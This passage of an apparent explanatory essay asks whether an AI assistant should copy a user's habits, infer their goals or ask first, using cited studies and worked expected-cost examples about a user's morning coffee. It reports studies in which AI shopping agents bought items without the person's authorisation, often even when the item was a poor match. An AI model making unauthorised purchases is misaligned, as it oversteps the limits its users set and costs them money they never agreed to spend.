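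The agent with past choices had its biggest advantage over the agent with instructions when people chose inconsistently. For example, a person may prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller one. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under standard theory the preference should stay the same. Each such reversal reduced accuracy by 2.6 points for the agent with past choices and 4.1 points for the agent with instructions. But the study counts an agent as correct whenever it matches the person, so it can't show whether the person would have wanted the reversal corrected.

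Among people for whom one agent did better, only 56 percent chose that agent, which is not significantly better than guessing. When an agent had both kinds of information and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 49 percent. So whether an agent follows a person's habits or their instructions can depend on which model it runs on.

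An agent can also match a person's typical choice and still change the overall pattern of their choices. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o choose between pairs of Facebook pages for 1,000 users who already followed both pages in every pair. When the agent knew something about the user, the pages it chose covered a range of topics 0.31 standard deviations narrower than random picks from the same pairs. A generic agent narrowed the range by 0.21 standard deviations, but shifted choices more strongly towards popular pages.

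In a second study, 348 people chose from 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and agents then chose from the same lists. Personalised agents, which worked from a summary of each person's ChatGPT history, picked less popular items than the people did. Their picks were spread across genres about as evenly as people's own, but were more similar to one another when compared using numerical representations of the items. The selection narrowed further when the researchers gave agents the person's actual choices of films or books, and when agents picked items one at a time. Agents given the actual choices still best preserved differences between people, so someone with unusually varied tastes tended to get a more varied selection.

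An agent that always picked the most likely option would produce this narrowing. It would serve Nora stew every evening and never toast, even if she likes some variety.

Someone who likes a product may still not want a shopping agent to buy it without asking. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) created shopping and hotel-booking cases from real customers' histories. Fifteen people took the customers' roles and said whether an agent should buy, confirm first or not buy. Even when the item suited the customer, came with full information, could be returned and had a normal price, 37 of 63 judgements were against buying without confirmation.

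Sixteen AI models were much more willing to buy. Without a personal policy to follow, they bought in 39 to 87 percent of the cases where the person had not authorised a purchase. They bought 89 percent of the time even when told that the item was a poor match for the customer's taste, so following preferences too eagerly doesn't fully explain their mistakes. A simple model trained on 30 to 40 of a person's own judgements did better, typically predicting 79 percent of that person's other decisions about automatic buying. But these judgements were specific to one kind of purchase. For the one person who judged all 270 cases, a model trained and tested on the same category, either clothing or hotels, was right 83 to 91 percent of the time, but less than a third of the time when tested on the other category.

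Agents also have their own quirks. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that different models chose very different products from the same set of eight. According to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), an outdated memory of a user can influence an agent's answer even when the agent recognises the newer memory. Such an agent might keep favouring coffee for Nora after she has told it she now prefers tea.

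### Reasons to respect a habit

Some habits come from an earlier decision. Someone who decides to exercise before work, and does so until it takes no thought, no longer has to settle the question every morning. The owner of the smart pantry had a routine of buying only small bags, and the pantry undid it by learning from his snacking. An assistant that made people reconsider every automatic choice would deprive them of the main benefit of having decided.

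People can also see their habits as part of who they are. In *Habit and Identity*, Verplanken and Sui (2019) asked 90 students how often they did each of 80 things, such as donating to charity or studying at the weekend, and how much each reflected their "true self". The correlation between the two ratings, calculated separately for each student, had a median of 0.46 and ranged from −0.19 to 0.89.

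In a second study, 482 students reported how frequently and automatically they did each activity, and the median correlation was 0.69. It was 0.71 for students who also said which value each activity would serve, and 0.65 for those who instead said what time of day they would do it. The difference is small, but it fits the idea that habits matter most to people's identity when those habits express a value.

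These correlations probably overstate how much people identify with their everyday habits, because Verplanken and Sui chose the 80 activities to represent basic values. They measured each habit with a single question, which may have captured how often people did something more than how automatically they did it. They also cite contrary findings, including a study in which students who reported on their behaviour every hour tended to describe their habits as unimportant to their goals. People can also identify with habits that harm them. In another study they cite, binge drinking correlated at 0.69 with seeing oneself as a binge drinker, but a student who sees themselves that way might still be grateful to a friend who didn't order the next round.

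Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, suggests that regulators should by default respect choices that mainly affect the chooser, provided those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free from bias. An assistant could treat habits the same way. It would leave the exercise routine alone, but tell the commuter if she was taking the slow road because she was wrong about the fast one.

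### Four rules for an assistant

Suppose an assistant is about to order Nora's morning drink, and she has bought coffee on most mornings. It could copy the habit, optimise the as-if reward, infer her goal and serve that, or ask her. Let the probability that she really prefers coffee be 0.6. If she does, bringing her tea costs her 4. If coffee is only a habit, bringing it costs her 3. Asking costs 0.5 for the interruption, and for now we can assume that she answers correctly. The expected costs are

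override the habit: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4

copy the habit: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2

ask: 0.5

At the usual counter, optimising the as-if reward means ordering coffee, so it also costs 1.2. The cost of serving an inferred goal depends on how well the assistant can tell a preference from a habit. If it misidentifies each 20 percent of the time, the expected cost is 0.2 × (2.4 + 1.2) = 0.72. Serving the inferred goal beats copying if the assistant is right more than two-thirds of the time, and beats asking if it is right more than about 86 percent of the time. Ellis and Huang's 74 percent doesn't measure this kind of accuracy, because an agent that copied a habit would also match the person's choices.

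The as-if reward and the copied habit differ when the setting changes. Suppose Nora is at a restaurant in the evening, where the probability that she wants coffee is only 0.3. The copied habit gives no guidance because she has never been in this situation. An assistant that optimises the as-if reward will still order coffee, with an expected loss of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, whereas the expected loss from ordering tea is 1.2.

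| Probability that she really prefers coffee | Order coffee | Order tea | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 0.5 |

Asking has the lowest expected loss when the probability is between 1/8 and 5/6. Outside that range, the assistant is sure enough to act without asking. The range shrinks as the loss from asking rises, and once that loss exceeds about 1.7, asking isn't worthwhile at any probability. At a probability of 0.6, the limit is 1.2.

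The calculation also changes if Nora makes the same choice every day. At a probability of 0.9, asking about a single coffee isn't worthwhile. But if the assistant remembers her answer, asking once carries a loss of 0.5, while following the habit for two mornings carries an expected loss of 0.6. Asking again every morning would remove this advantage.

Her answer may also be wrong, because people sometimes defend choices they never made. If she misreports her preference with probability e, asking has an expected loss of 0.5 + 3.6e. Copying the habit has a lower expected loss if she is wrong more than about 19 percent of the time.

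How much an assistant's questions burden people depends on when and how it asks them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) had 48 people supervise agents on multi-step tasks and correct their mistakes. People took 13.54 percent less time with well-timed checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of them preferred the well-timed checks. But in *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) found that requiring people to consider a choice between investments made them more willing to let someone else choose. Someone who has to answer too many questions may just tell the assistant to decide, and it would then have to choose without their answers.

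A good question could also help Nora work out what she wants. *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes algorithms that act as "thought partners" and help people find what they would choose on their most considered judgement. If an assistant could do this, asking might be worthwhile even when it is more trouble than the mistake it prevents today.

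### When the action can be undone

Now suppose Nora can exchange a wrong drink at a cost of 1. Copying the habit then has an expected cost of only 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the assistant should order coffee without asking. This assumes that she notices the mistake, which is doubtful if she drinks her usual coffee without thinking. If she notices only half the time, the expected cost is 0.4 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.8.

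She would almost certainly notice an unexpected tea. The expected loss from ordering it is therefore 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, which is less than the loss from copying the habit but slightly more than the 0.5 from asking. If she were in a meeting and the loss from interrupting her were more than 0.6, bringing tea would be the best choice. Her reaction would also give the assistant some evidence about what she prefers.

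If the action can't be undone, asking is worthwhile even when the assistant is fairly confident. Suppose it is about to renew a non-refundable yearly coffee subscription, which would cost Nora 10 if coffee were only a habit. The assistant should ask unless it is more than 95 percent sure that she wants the coffee. The models that Shimizu and colleagues tested were not reliably this careful. When the user's instructions were cautious, the models held back from buying non-returnable clothes in 92 percent of cases, but when the instructions were permissive, they did so in only 17 percent.

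An assistant can also prepare an action without completing it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) distinguishes acting from "assisting", which includes preparing a draft that the user can reject. For Nora, this could mean putting the coffee in an online basket and leaving her to pay. That interrupts her less than a question would, but she may approve a familiar basket as automatically as she used to order at the counter. If so, an assistant that learned from her approval would become more confident that she wanted coffee without having found out whether she did.
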